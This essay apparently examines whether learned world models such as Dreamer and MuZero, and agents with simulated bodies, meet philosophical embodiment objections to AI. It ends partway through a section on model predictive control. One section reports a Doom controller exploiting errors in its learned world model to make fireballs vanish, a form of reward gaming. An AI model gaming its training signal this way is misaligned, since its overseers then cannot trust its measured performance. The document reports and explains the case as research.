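# Do Learned World Models and Simulated Bodies Answer Embodiment Objections to AI?

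## What do embodiment objections say artificial minds lack?

Embodiment objections to artificial intelligence are arguments that a mind needs a body through which it senses and acts, and that a machine without one lacks something essential to thinking. They come from embodied cognition, a research programme spanning philosophy, psychology and robotics. Its members reject or revise the view that the brain is a kind of computer, which takes in symbols, transforms them by rules and produces an output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, they share the idea that the body, or its interactions with the environment, contributes to cognition in ways this view cannot accommodate. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) judge in *The Enactive Approach* that Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) is probably the earliest statement of the position. Dreyfus was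 writing about programs that manipulated symbols, but critics now make similar arguments about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in very large collections of text.

The everyday objection is that an AI system has read a great deal about hammers but has never held one. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) present a version of this objection to machine-learning researchers in *Position*, arguing that language models learn from fixed datasets selected by engineers, cannot seek new information, and do not care whether what they produce is true. They concede that later rounds of training involve some interaction with users, so "fixed" is a little too strong. The larger problem is that the objection treats several different deficiencies as one. Attaching a robot arm to a language model would let it hold a hammer but would not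 make it care whether what it produces is true.

The hammer sentence covers at least five complaints. The model has never swung the tool, felt the result and adjusted the next swing. It has no arm whose weight and stiffness shape the swing. It knows hammers only from descriptions. Nothing happens to it if the hammer lands on a thumb. And it has no purposes of its own that would make a hammer matter more than other things in the room. The corresponding requirements are a closed sensorimotor loop, a body whose physical properties shape its actions, contact with the real world, stakes, and the agent's own sense of relevance.

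### The five demands

A sensorimotor loop is the cycle in which an agent's actions change what it senses and what it senses guides its next action. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, give the example of walking around a table, where the view changes with each step and the perceiver learns how the changes go with the steps. They also describe a device for people who have lost their sight, which turns images from a head-mounted camera into touch on the skin or tongue. One user could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs after only hours of practice, but the device worked only if the user controlled the camera's movements. Paolo and colleagues cite an older experiment, which Held and Hein published in 1963, in which two kittens received the same visual input from a carousel. One kitten's own movements drove the carousel while the other rode passively, and only the active kitten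 developed normal vision. Both kittens had bodies, real surroundings and lives to lose, so the comparison isolates the loop better than most evidence in this literature. However, the experiment concerns how kittens develop and leaves open whether a machine could reach the same competence some other way.

According to some embodiment objections, artificial minds lack a body whose anatomy and mechanics contribute to perception and control. A horse's eyes sit on the sides of its head, so each covers an arc of about 200 to 210 degrees, but the two fields overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees, against roughly 135 in humans. Newen and Gallagher report that horses judge depth several times better where both eyes can see, so the placement of the eyes determines much about what the animal can perceive, even before its brain processes the input. Similarly, when a soft robotic gripper moulds itself to an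 object, its controller doesn't have to compute where each finger should go. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, cite this kind of engineering as proof that physical structure can simplify control, and criticize most of AI for treating the body as an interface for carrying out decisions already made elsewhere.

Contact with the real world is a separate requirement, because an agent can have a body and a loop of perception and action inside a computer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expressed this requirement when he wrote that "the world is its own best model". Rafiee and Sutton take him to mean that the world always holds more, and more current, information than any internal copy. They borrow an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in which a system learns from observation how traffic lights behave and may predict green, yellow and red without error. It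 cannot cope when the light breaks or someone has to stop the traffic, because its competence depends on the world continuing to resemble its data. The example combines two limitations, since the system has never intervened in anything and has never encountered a broken light. An agent that practised in simulated traffic would do more than watch, but it could still fail at the first fault its programmers had not imagined.

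Stakes are what a system itself can gain or lose by its actions, as opposed to a score that others assign. A chess program is in the same condition whether it wins or loses, whereas a fox that keeps failing to catch prey dies. From the early 1990s on, roboticists inspired by Brooks built machines with working sensorimotor loops, but some sympathisers still thought them inadequate. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, quotes Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2003 verdict that a closed loop "does not fully solve the problem of meaning in AI". Froese and Tom Ziemke later developed this idea into design principles for artificial agents.

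The demand that an agent have its own sense of relevance goes back to Dreyfus, who argued that a fact has no significance until something marks it as relevant, and that a program can only do the marking with further facts. The relevance problem is how a system can tell what matters in a situation without a designer having settled it. A person can sit on a chair or stand on it to change a bulb, but its exact shade of brown, though just as visible, usually doesn't matter. Having something to lose and having a sense of relevance often go together, but an agent can have one without the other. A battery-powered robot could have a charge to lose while its engineers decided which features of the room it would register. Conversely, some researchers build agents that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings better. Such an agent chooses for itself what to explore and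 loses nothing if it explores badly, though a person wrote the rule that makes it curious.

### Enactivism and the bacterium

Among philosophers, enactivists press hardest on stakes and relevance. They hold that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining being makes sense of its surroundings, and their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, describe how the cell tumbles until it happens on a direction in which its exposure to sugar rises, then swims that way. Sugar is food for the bacterium because of how its metabolism works, not because of anything in the sugar molecule alone. Enactivists call this behaviour sense-making because the bacterium treats things as good or bad for its own continued existence.

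Two further terms explain why they think a bacterium can do this and a thermostat cannot. The first is autonomy. In this literature, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on and sustain one another, so that the system produces its own identity. This has little to do with running without human supervision. In a cell, the membrane makes the inner chemical reactions possible by keeping catalysts from drifting away, and those reactions produce the materials that repair the membrane. The cell still needs things from outside, as a plant needs the sun, but its internal processes form a closed loop of mutual support.

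The other term is precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if it stopped acting to maintain itself. A cell soon ceases to be a cell when its metabolism stops, whereas an engine left off for a year is still an engine. Di Paolo and Thompson add this condition because mutual support alone is easy to achieve. The squares of a cellular automaton, a grid that updates by simple rules, can hold one another in a steady state without anything being at risk. They also require that the system register conditions as better or worse and regulate itself accordingly. Otherwise survival would be all or nothing, and more sugar could not be better for the system than less.

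Some of this can be tested by experiment. For decades biologists assumed that hunger made no difference to how bacteria follow chemicals. Di Paolo and Thompson cite work showing that this assumption often fails. Some species are not attracted to chemicals that excite the same sensors as food but that they cannot metabolise. If the metabolism of one attractant is blocked, the bacteria stop pursuing that attractant but still pursue others. If a different usable food is present, they stop pursuing every attractant tested. So what these bacteria pursue depends on what they can live on, not only on what they can sense. The claim that sugar therefore *means* something to a bacterium is a philosophical step beyond the data, and Thompson and Stapleton decline to argue over whether to call its behaviour cognitive or "proto-cognitive".

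Biology also poses problems for the concept of autonomy. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and on the microbes that live in animal bodies challenges the idea that organisms produce and sustain themselves, since much of it seems to show that they depend on others. An enactivist can answer that the network of mutually supporting processes may extend beyond a single organism, as Di Paolo and Thompson's definition allows. But that answer makes it harder to draw the boundary of a "self", which enactivists rely on when they deny that present-day machines have selves.

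### Weaker and stronger claims

People who call cognition embodied disagree about what embodiment requires. Newen and Gallagher describe an undemanding version, "weak" embodiment, which claims that thinking recruits the brain areas that handle sensing and movement. Hearing the word "kick", for example, activates the area for the foot. Taken alone, this requires no particular body, only the right sort of processing. Paolo and colleagues are nearly as permissive about machines. They count anything that perceives, acts on, learns from and adapts to its environment as embodied, and their example is an intelligent router managing traffic in a telecommunications network. A router can perceive and act in a closed loop, but it is hard to see what would be at stake for it.

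Most other embodiment theorists ask for the loop and a body that does part of the cognitive work, and some add contact with the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strands of enactivism. Sensorimotor enactivists concentrate on perception as active exploration, and radical enactivists on explaining cognition without mental representations. The third strand, which descends from the theory of living systems and includes Di Paolo and Thompson, is the one that asks for all five.

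Much of the disagreement is about whether the body is a cause of cognition or a part of it. Newen and Gallagher illustrate the difference with a car, which needs fuel to run but is still a car when the tank is empty, whereas the motor is part of what makes it a car. If the body is like the fuel, a simulator or a well-trained network might do the same job, and the objection becomes a practical one about how well the substitute works. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that the body is like the motor. They also define a body as an autonomous and precarious system, so even a humanoid robot with excellent hands would not have a body in their sense. Critics such as Adams and Aizawa reply that such theorists mistake causes of cognition for parts of it. Newen and Gallagher think this dispute will stay unresolved until the parties agree on some of its central concepts.

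Embodiment, understanding and consciousness are also separate questions, though writers on all sides slide between them. *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025), written from an enactive standpoint, distinguishes responding to a stimulus from being able to feel. Newen and Gallagher discuss Sophia, a humanoid robot that can make a frightened face and could flee from a dangerous dog, and conclude that despite its physical body it lacks bodily arousal and the experience of fear. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents enactivists with a dilemma about understanding. Language models show a linguistic competence that embodied theories long held to be impossible without a living being's perspective, so either the models make sense of things without a biological body, or that competence never required sense-making. Neither conclusion gives a language model a body, and the dispute over world models and simulated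 bodies is primarily about embodiment.

### Two replies from AI

AI researchers now build systems that seem to supply some of what the objectors say is missing. Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, which is usually a neural network. Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning the part of AI closest to enactivism, because the agent gathers its own data by acting and evaluates its actions by their results. They grant that the likeness is partial, because a person still writes the reward, so the standard of success comes from outside the agent.

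One reply to these objections uses learned world models, which are networks that learn from data to predict what comes next, often given an action. The other uses physics simulators, which compute motion and contact from rules that programmers wrote. In a simulator, researchers can give an agent a simulated body with joints, sensors and forces.

An agent can learn a model of its environment and then train its policy on events that the model generates. A neural network can control a rodent body in a physics simulator. A video world model can generate video that changes in response to what a user or an agent does.

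The simulated rodent, the video model and the agent that trains inside its own model each seem to meet some embodiment demands well and others poorly. The rodent has a closed loop between sensing and acting, and the weight and joints of its limbs constrain how it moves, but its floor and gravity are equations. Unlike the rodent, a video model may have learned from recordings of real streets, but it has no body to walk down one. The agent acts and observes the results, but those results are its own model's predictions. When any of the three fails, the result is usually a worse score.

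## How does an agent learn a world model and train inside it?

An agent that trains inside its own model acts in its environment, which in most of this research is a video game or a physics simulator, and records what happens. A neural network learns from those records to generate events that the agent can practise on. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, as opposed to model-free methods, which improve the agent's policy without predicting what the environment will do. A learned model can generate practice in bulk, which helps when experience in the environment is scarce or dangerous to collect. A robot with a half-trained policy, for example, may break itself or something nearby.

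The training cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy and stores each observation, action and reward in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
2. An encoder network compresses each observation, such as a game screen, into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state.
3. The world model learns to predict the next hidden state and the reward from the current state and the action.
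4. Starting from a stored situation, the model generates imagined rollouts, in which the policy chooses the actions and the model predicts what follows.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it more often chooses the actions that led to high predicted reward.
6. The agent returns to the environment with the improved policy, gathers new experience, and the cycle starts again.

Step 6 matters because a better policy reaches situations that the old data doesn't cover. An agent that has never made a pickaxe has no recordings of what lies underground, so its model cannot have learned to predict it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents the cycle as a single algorithm in which the world model and the policy learn alongside each other.

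### The recurrent state-space model

Danijar Hafner and his colleagues developed the best-known agents of this kind, the Dreamer agents, over several generations. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model made up of six networks that learn together.

| Network | Equation | Role |
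|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | Updates the memory of what has happened so far |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ ∣ hₜ, xₜ) | Compresses the current observation, given the memory |
| Dynamics predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ ∣ hₜ) | Guesses that compressed state without the observation |
| Reward predictor | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) | Predicts the reward |
| Continue predictor | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) | Predicts whether the episode goes on |
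| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ ∣ hₜ, zₜ) | Reconstructs the observation |

The subscript t numbers the time step. The observation is x, the action is a, and the reward is r, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. A hat marks a prediction. The sign ~ means the value on the left is drawn at random from a probability distribution, and the upright bar means "given". The letters f, q and p stand for networks.

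The world model's state has two parts. One, the memory h, is calculated from the past by a fixed rule, so the same history always gives the same h. The other, z, is random, which lets the model represent things the past doesn't determine, such as what is around a corner.

The encoder and the dynamics predictor both estimate z, but only the encoder receives the current observation. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts this design to check trained agents for failures, uses the statistical terms "posterior" for the encoder's estimate and "prior" for the dynamics predictor's. During imagination there is no observation, so the model uses only the prior, and the quality of a rollout is limited by the quality of the dynamics predictor's estimates.

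Training reduces a weighted sum of three errors:

total error = prediction error + dynamics error + 0.1 × representation error

The prediction error covers the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The dynamics error and the representation error both measure how far the prior is from the posterior. The dynamics error trains the predictor to match the encoder, and the representation error, weighted ten times less, trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. Without a safeguard, the encoder could make every state perfectly predictable by discarding all information about the observation. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch both errors off once the gap falls below a small threshold. The decoder also has to reconstruct the observation from z, so z must retain what was on the screen.

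### One imagined rollout

DreamerV3 has two more networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates a state's value, which is the total reward the current policy would collect from there. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ of 0.997.

In *Minecraft*, a video game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for its first log. The replay buffer holds a frame from when the agent stood in front of a tree. The encoder turns this frame, the only one in the rollout that comes from the game, into z₁, which together with the memory h₁ forms the starting state. The actor takes this state as input and draws an action, "hit". The sequence model computes h₂ from h₁, z₁ and the action, and the dynamics predictor draws ẑ₂ from h₂. The reward predictor outputs 0. The actor hits again, the model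 computes a third state, and the predicted reward is again 0. On the third hit, the model predicts that the log comes loose, with a reward of 1, and the rollout ends in a fourth state.

The agent now has to work out how good those actions were. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here R is the estimated return from a step onwards and v is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The number λ, which is 0.95 in DreamerV3, sets how much R relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. The calculation runs backwards from the last state, where R equals the critic's estimate. If the critic values the four states at 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.0, the return from the third hit is 1 + 0.997 × 2.0, or 2.99. The return from the second hit is 2.96, and from the first it is 2.91.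 This is higher than the critic's estimate of 2.1 for the first state, so training raises that estimate and makes "hit" more likely in similar states. A small bonus for unpredictable choices keeps the actor exploring.

DreamerV3's rollouts are about 15 steps long. The *Minecraft* agent takes 20 steps per second, so each rollout covers less than a second of play, whereas an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The actor can learn about anything beyond the rollout only through the critic's estimates. Short rollouts are a compromise, because prediction errors build up as a rollout gets longer, and starting a new one from a recorded state clears them.

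### Racing cars, Doom and an exploited dream

The modern form of this method dates from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits that paper with first making training inside a compressed model work at scale from raw pixels, but calls it a revival because Schmidhuber had proposed pairing a controller with a learned model in 1990.

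Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts. V, for vision, compresses each frame into a short vector, 32 numbers in the racing task. M, for memory, is a recurrent network that predicts a probability distribution over the next vector, given the current one, the action and its own hidden state. C, the controller, is a single linear layer that maps the vector and M's hidden state to an action. In the racing task, V has more than four million parameters and C has 867. They kept C small so that they could train it by evolution, testing many sets of parameters and generating new sets from the best ones.

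In the racing task, the agent drives around randomly generated tracks seen from above, and solving the task requires an average of 900 points over 100 trials. V and M learned from 10,000 runs in which a program acted at random. A controller given only V's output averaged 632 and wobbled on the corners. With M's hidden state added, it averaged 906, against 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. The controller trained in the racing game itself rather than in the "dream", so the result shows only that a predictive model supplies useful features for control.

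Ha and Schmidhuber next used a task from the shooter game *Doom*, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task. For this task, M also learned to predict whether the agent dies. They trained the controller entirely inside M, then tested it in the real *Doom* to see whether the skill transferred. They could adjust M's randomness with a setting called temperature, which greatly affected the results.

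| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies with nearly perfect dream scores did slightly worse in the actual game than a policy that acts at random, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the model became almost deterministic and got stuck in one possible future, where monsters never fire whatever the agent does. The policy survived in the dream because it faced no danger there.

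In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller also learned to exploit flaws in M. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read M's hidden state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. This is usually called model exploitation, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of AI exploits, lists the case under "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

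This problem is general because any learned model has errors, and some of them overestimate the reward. A training procedure that searches for high predicted reward can't distinguish those errors from real opportunities, so the policy tends to move towards the places where the model is wrong. Randomness helps because a trick that works only some of the time earns less reward than a skill that works in most versions of the dream. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn in, as the last row of the table begins to show.

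At a temperature of 1.15, the policy beat the best leaderboard score of 820 without having practised in the game, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. Choosing the temperature by dream score would have selected the worst one. Ha and Schmidhuber could only tell which setting worked by running each policy in the game, so they still needed the game to choose the temperature, even though the controller didn't train in it.

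For harder tasks they proposed repeating the cycle, so that the agent collects new data from the environment and retrains the model on it. Their model needed only one round because random play already covered most of what can happen in a single room. Repeating the cycle also helps prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors. A policy that relies on vanishing fireballs will fail in the real game, and the recording of that failure becomes training data for the model.

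### MuZero and the question of what to predict

Ha and Schmidhuber's vision network learned by reconstructing the screen, and so does DreamerV3's encoder. MuZero, a DeepMind system, shows that a useful world model can do without this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict only three things: the reward, the value and the policy, meaning the move it is likely to choose. One network turns the past observations into a hidden state s⁰. A second takes a state and a hypothetical action and returns a reward and a new state, and a third reads the policy and the value off any state:

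rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) and pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscript k counts hypothetical steps into the future, and training compares the predictions with what happened over five such steps. The hidden state need not resemble the board or the screen. If some feature of the picture never affects rewards or decisions, training does not push the model to keep it.

MuZero also differs from Dreamer in when it uses its model. Dreamer imagines possible futures during training, so its actor can choose an action without looking ahead. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, calls this background planning. MuZero searches through possible continuations before every move, 800 of them in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then makes one move in the actual game and searches again from the new observation.

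In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans in the same way but has the rules built in. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous model-free agent. In Go, MuZero also kept pace with AlphaZero's perfect model when both searched a hundred times longer than MuZero had in training. In Atari, the benefit of longer search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model.

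DreamerV3 is evidence for the opposite choice about what to predict. Experiments blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal states, and performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A model that learns to predict everything on the screen uses capacity on irrelevant detail, but it can learn from data without rewards, which later became important.

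### Diamonds in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, using the same settings throughout. It outscored PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in every domain. On the mazes, it beat two specialised agents that had ten times as much data.

DreamerV3's most famous result is in *Minecraft*, where finding a diamond had been a research challenge for years. The player must gather wood, craft tools, dig for stone and iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and find the ore, in a new random world each time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that the agent received 1 point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, plus tiny rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health.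 It learned without human recordings. After 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, all ten training runs had found at least one diamond. Three strong model-free algorithms with the same experience found none. DreamerV3's average score was 9.1 points, and theirs ranged from 5.1 to 7.1.

Finding a diamond at least once in 1,400 hours is a lenient standard, and by the end of training the agents collected one in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the recurrent model's limited long-term memory is one reason for the low rate. The interface also simplified the task, because crafting an item took a single command and breaking blocks was easier than in the ordinary game. The 12 rewarded items amount to a route that people laid out for the agent. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing, so without the intermediate rewards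 the agent would have had almost no signal to follow.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it interact with the game until the final test. They gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. They also replaced the recurrent model with a larger transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The transformer generates each new frame in compressed form, starting from random noise and refining it in four passes.

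The world model first learned to predict the video, given the actions. Next, the network learned to copy the contractors' actions and to predict rewards for 20 subtasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that began from recorded moments.

This agent could not go back to the game to discover its mistakes, so its designers needed other ways to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the model. They penalised the policy for straying far from how the contractors played, which keeps it near situations the model has seen. They also designed the network so that its predictions of the world could depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its current task. The policy learned to copy from clips in which players succeeded, but the world model kept learning from ordinary clips. Otherwise the model might have learned that attempts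 generally succeed, which would have made practice inside it misleadingly easy.

In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. For comparison, Hafner and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model to copy the same contractors, and it made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. VPT, an older OpenAI agent that had learned from about a hundred times more video, mostly got no further than sticks. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had human examples, episodes twice as long and a fixed sequence of subtasks to prompt it, but had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

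Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks inside the models, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's developers call its model "far from a full clone of the game". It has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes blur or turn into other items.

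### After Dreamer 4

Later researchers have applied the method to robotics and tried to reduce the computation it needs. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an October survey, describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a model that predicts future camera frames and whether the task succeeded. A fixed model fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits, so World-VLA-Loop feeds that policy's runs back into the model, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's repeated cycle. The survey also describes Horizon Imagination, which refines several future frames at once so that long rollouts take less computation.

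Other work broadens the range of tasks or makes modest improvements. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* introduces Newt, a single world model that takes instructions in language, and a benchmark of 200 control tasks. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, changed Dreamer to follow several possible futures in parallel, which raised its score by 4.5% on one small game of tag. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) found that several known techniques, including a reward that the agent generates itself, improve agents with little data. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a version of this self-generated reward in 2018, with the agent rewarded wherever its model predicts badly. These systems tackle different problems from Dreamer 4, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Hafner has left Google DeepMind to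 run Embo, a company that develops control systems for general-purpose robots.

### How much of the loop is real

When DreamerV3 plays *Minecraft*, it satisfies the demand for a closed sensorimotor loop, since each frame it receives depends on its previous actions. But the actor learned its behaviour almost entirely from consequences that its world model predicted. In these runs, the networks trained on 32 stored steps for every new step in the game. If each stored step began a rollout of 15 steps, the actor took about 480 imagined steps for every real one.

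Dreamer 4's policy took no steps in the real game before its test, so it is a useful case for asking whether acting in an imagined environment helps an agent learn. Hafner and colleagues compared the policy before and after imagination training. Before, it had only copied recorded actions. Afterwards, it had also chosen its own actions and learned from their predicted results, although the recordings were the same and most of the network had stayed frozen. Imagination training raised its success rates in the real game and got it to each milestone sooner, and its lead over agents that only copied was larger on the harder items. This resembles the case of the active kitten in Held and Hein's carousel, but the before-and-after comparison is less clean because imagination training also gave the policy a reward to pursue, which may account for some of the gain.

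An embodiment theorist can accept this result and still object to what the agent interacted with. The *Doom* policy trained at a temperature of 0.1 also acted, observed the results and adjusted, but it adjusted to a simulated room where the monsters didn't fire. DreamerV3 can correct that kind of mistake when it next plays the real game. Dreamer 4 could not, and Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of corrective experience in the environment among the next steps.

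## Is the world still its own best model?

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), published thirty-five years before Dreamer 4, Rodney Brooks proposed that because internal models can be wrong, robots should do without a central model and look at the world again instead.

### Robots without a central model

Most AI researchers at the time expected a robot's sensors to supply a symbolic description of its surroundings, from which a reasoning program would work out what to do. Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built robots in layers instead. Each layer connected sensing to action on its own, and a new layer could override the ones beneath it without replacing them.

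Allen, their first robot, sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had returned it. A second layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Because the obstacle-avoiding layer might deflect the robot from this course, the third layer tracked how the robot had actually moved and sent down corrections.

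Herbert was a robot that wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks. Its can-finding behaviour lined it up with a can but sent no message to the arm, which started moving when its own controllers detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found it. Brooks attributed this flexibility to Herbert's lack of internal expectations about what would happen next. Herbert could exploit a lucky chance and react to an object about to hit it.

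Rodney Brooks objected to internal models partly because they go out of date. A program's description of a room starts to become inaccurate as soon as it is built, since people move the furniture and the robot's own movements don't go exactly as planned. The world itself is always up to date. "The trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough," he wrote.

Sensing also took little computation. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving objects, each ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates. A robot with a central model has to convert its sensor readings into a general description and keep it up to date. If the robot pushes a desk, its program needs rules to infer that the cup on the desk has moved and the wall hasn't. The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. A robot that looks again doesn't have to keep a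 description up to date.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour. He also complained that AI researchers had invented tidy formal descriptions of the world and assumed that sensory systems would one day produce them.

### What the slogan allows

Brooks argued that a robot does not need one central description for all its behaviours to consult, but he accepted that it could have memory and even a map. Toto, a later robot, followed walls and corridors and assigned a small piece of its control network to each landmark it recognised. Links between neighbouring landmarks formed a map, which Toto used to travel to a place that a person had selected by pressing a button. Herbert had worked well because it had no expectations, but Toto improved when its programmer, Maja Mataric, added expectations about which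 landmark should come next, which let it recover after getting lost.

He also claimed that the world contains every detail there is to know. This is true, but it is less of an advantage than the world being up to date, because an agent rarely needs every detail. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. MuZero, for example, never learned to reconstruct the screen.

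The slogan's larger limitation is that a robot can sense only the present. It can detect stairs ahead, but it can't sense what would happen if it rolled off them without actually doing so. Herbert could reach for a can, miss and try again, so it rarely needed to know the result of an action in advance. Brooks acknowledged that his approach had produced fairly simple behaviour in messy surroundings, and that he still only hoped to extend it to more sophisticated tasks.

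### How small errors grow

An agent that needs to know results in advance has to predict them, and prediction errors can accumulate in a way that sensing errors do not, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and the model never recovers by luck. The chance that every step is correct is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for a five-step prediction, about 86% for a 15-step rollout like DreamerV3's, and about 61% for 50 steps.

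Real models may do better or worse than this. A small error in the predicted position of a ball rolling into a bowl shrinks, because the ball ends up at the bottom anyway, but a small error in the angle of a balancing pole grows. Mistakes are also often not independent, because after one wrong prediction the model has to continue from a state that may never occur in reality and is unlike anything in its training data.

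What matters to an agent is how much reward such errors can cost. A standard result called the simulation lemma gives a limit. It compares the total reward that a fixed policy earns in the real environment, V, with the total it earns in the model, V̂:

|V − V̂| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The error ε is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, in any situation and for any action. The formula assumes that the model gets the rewards right.

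*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that limits how far a model's errors can distort an estimate of total future reward. If the reward at each step is between 0 and R and the discount factor is γ, the total future reward from any state lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). A model that misplaces a share ε of the probability in one step can therefore distort the estimate by at most γεR/(1 − γ). A distortion of this size can occur at every later step too, and their discounted sum is at most γεR/(1 − γ)².

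The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasises that the possible loss grows with the square of this horizon. Errors in predicting rewards matter less because their effect does not accumulate in the same way. The table applies the formula to a model with ε of 1% and a maximum reward of 1 per step. It also shows a lower limit, which follows from counting only the rewards after the model's first mistake.

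| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, which is also the largest possible total reward | Limit from the lemma | Limit counting only rewards after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

Over a short horizon, a model that is 99% right gives nearly the right answer. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the simulation lemma allows the same model an error in predicted reward more than three times the greatest possible total, so it guarantees nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a better bound that grows less than proportionally with the model's error, and proves that no tighter one is possible. These bounds describe worst cases, and most policies lose much less. The loss can double when an agent uses the model to choose among policies, because the model may overestimate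 the chosen policy and underestimate the best one.

A limit based on the model's worst error is also hard to use, because nobody can measure a model's error in every situation. The survey therefore gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error over the training data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. A model that is 99% accurate on recorded play may be much less accurate for a policy that plays differently, which is why Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for departing from the recorded play.

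### Correcting the model as it goes

An agent can avoid relying on a 50-step prediction by planning ahead with its model, carrying out only the first few actions, observing what happened, and planning again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control, and MuZero does it when it searches again before every move.

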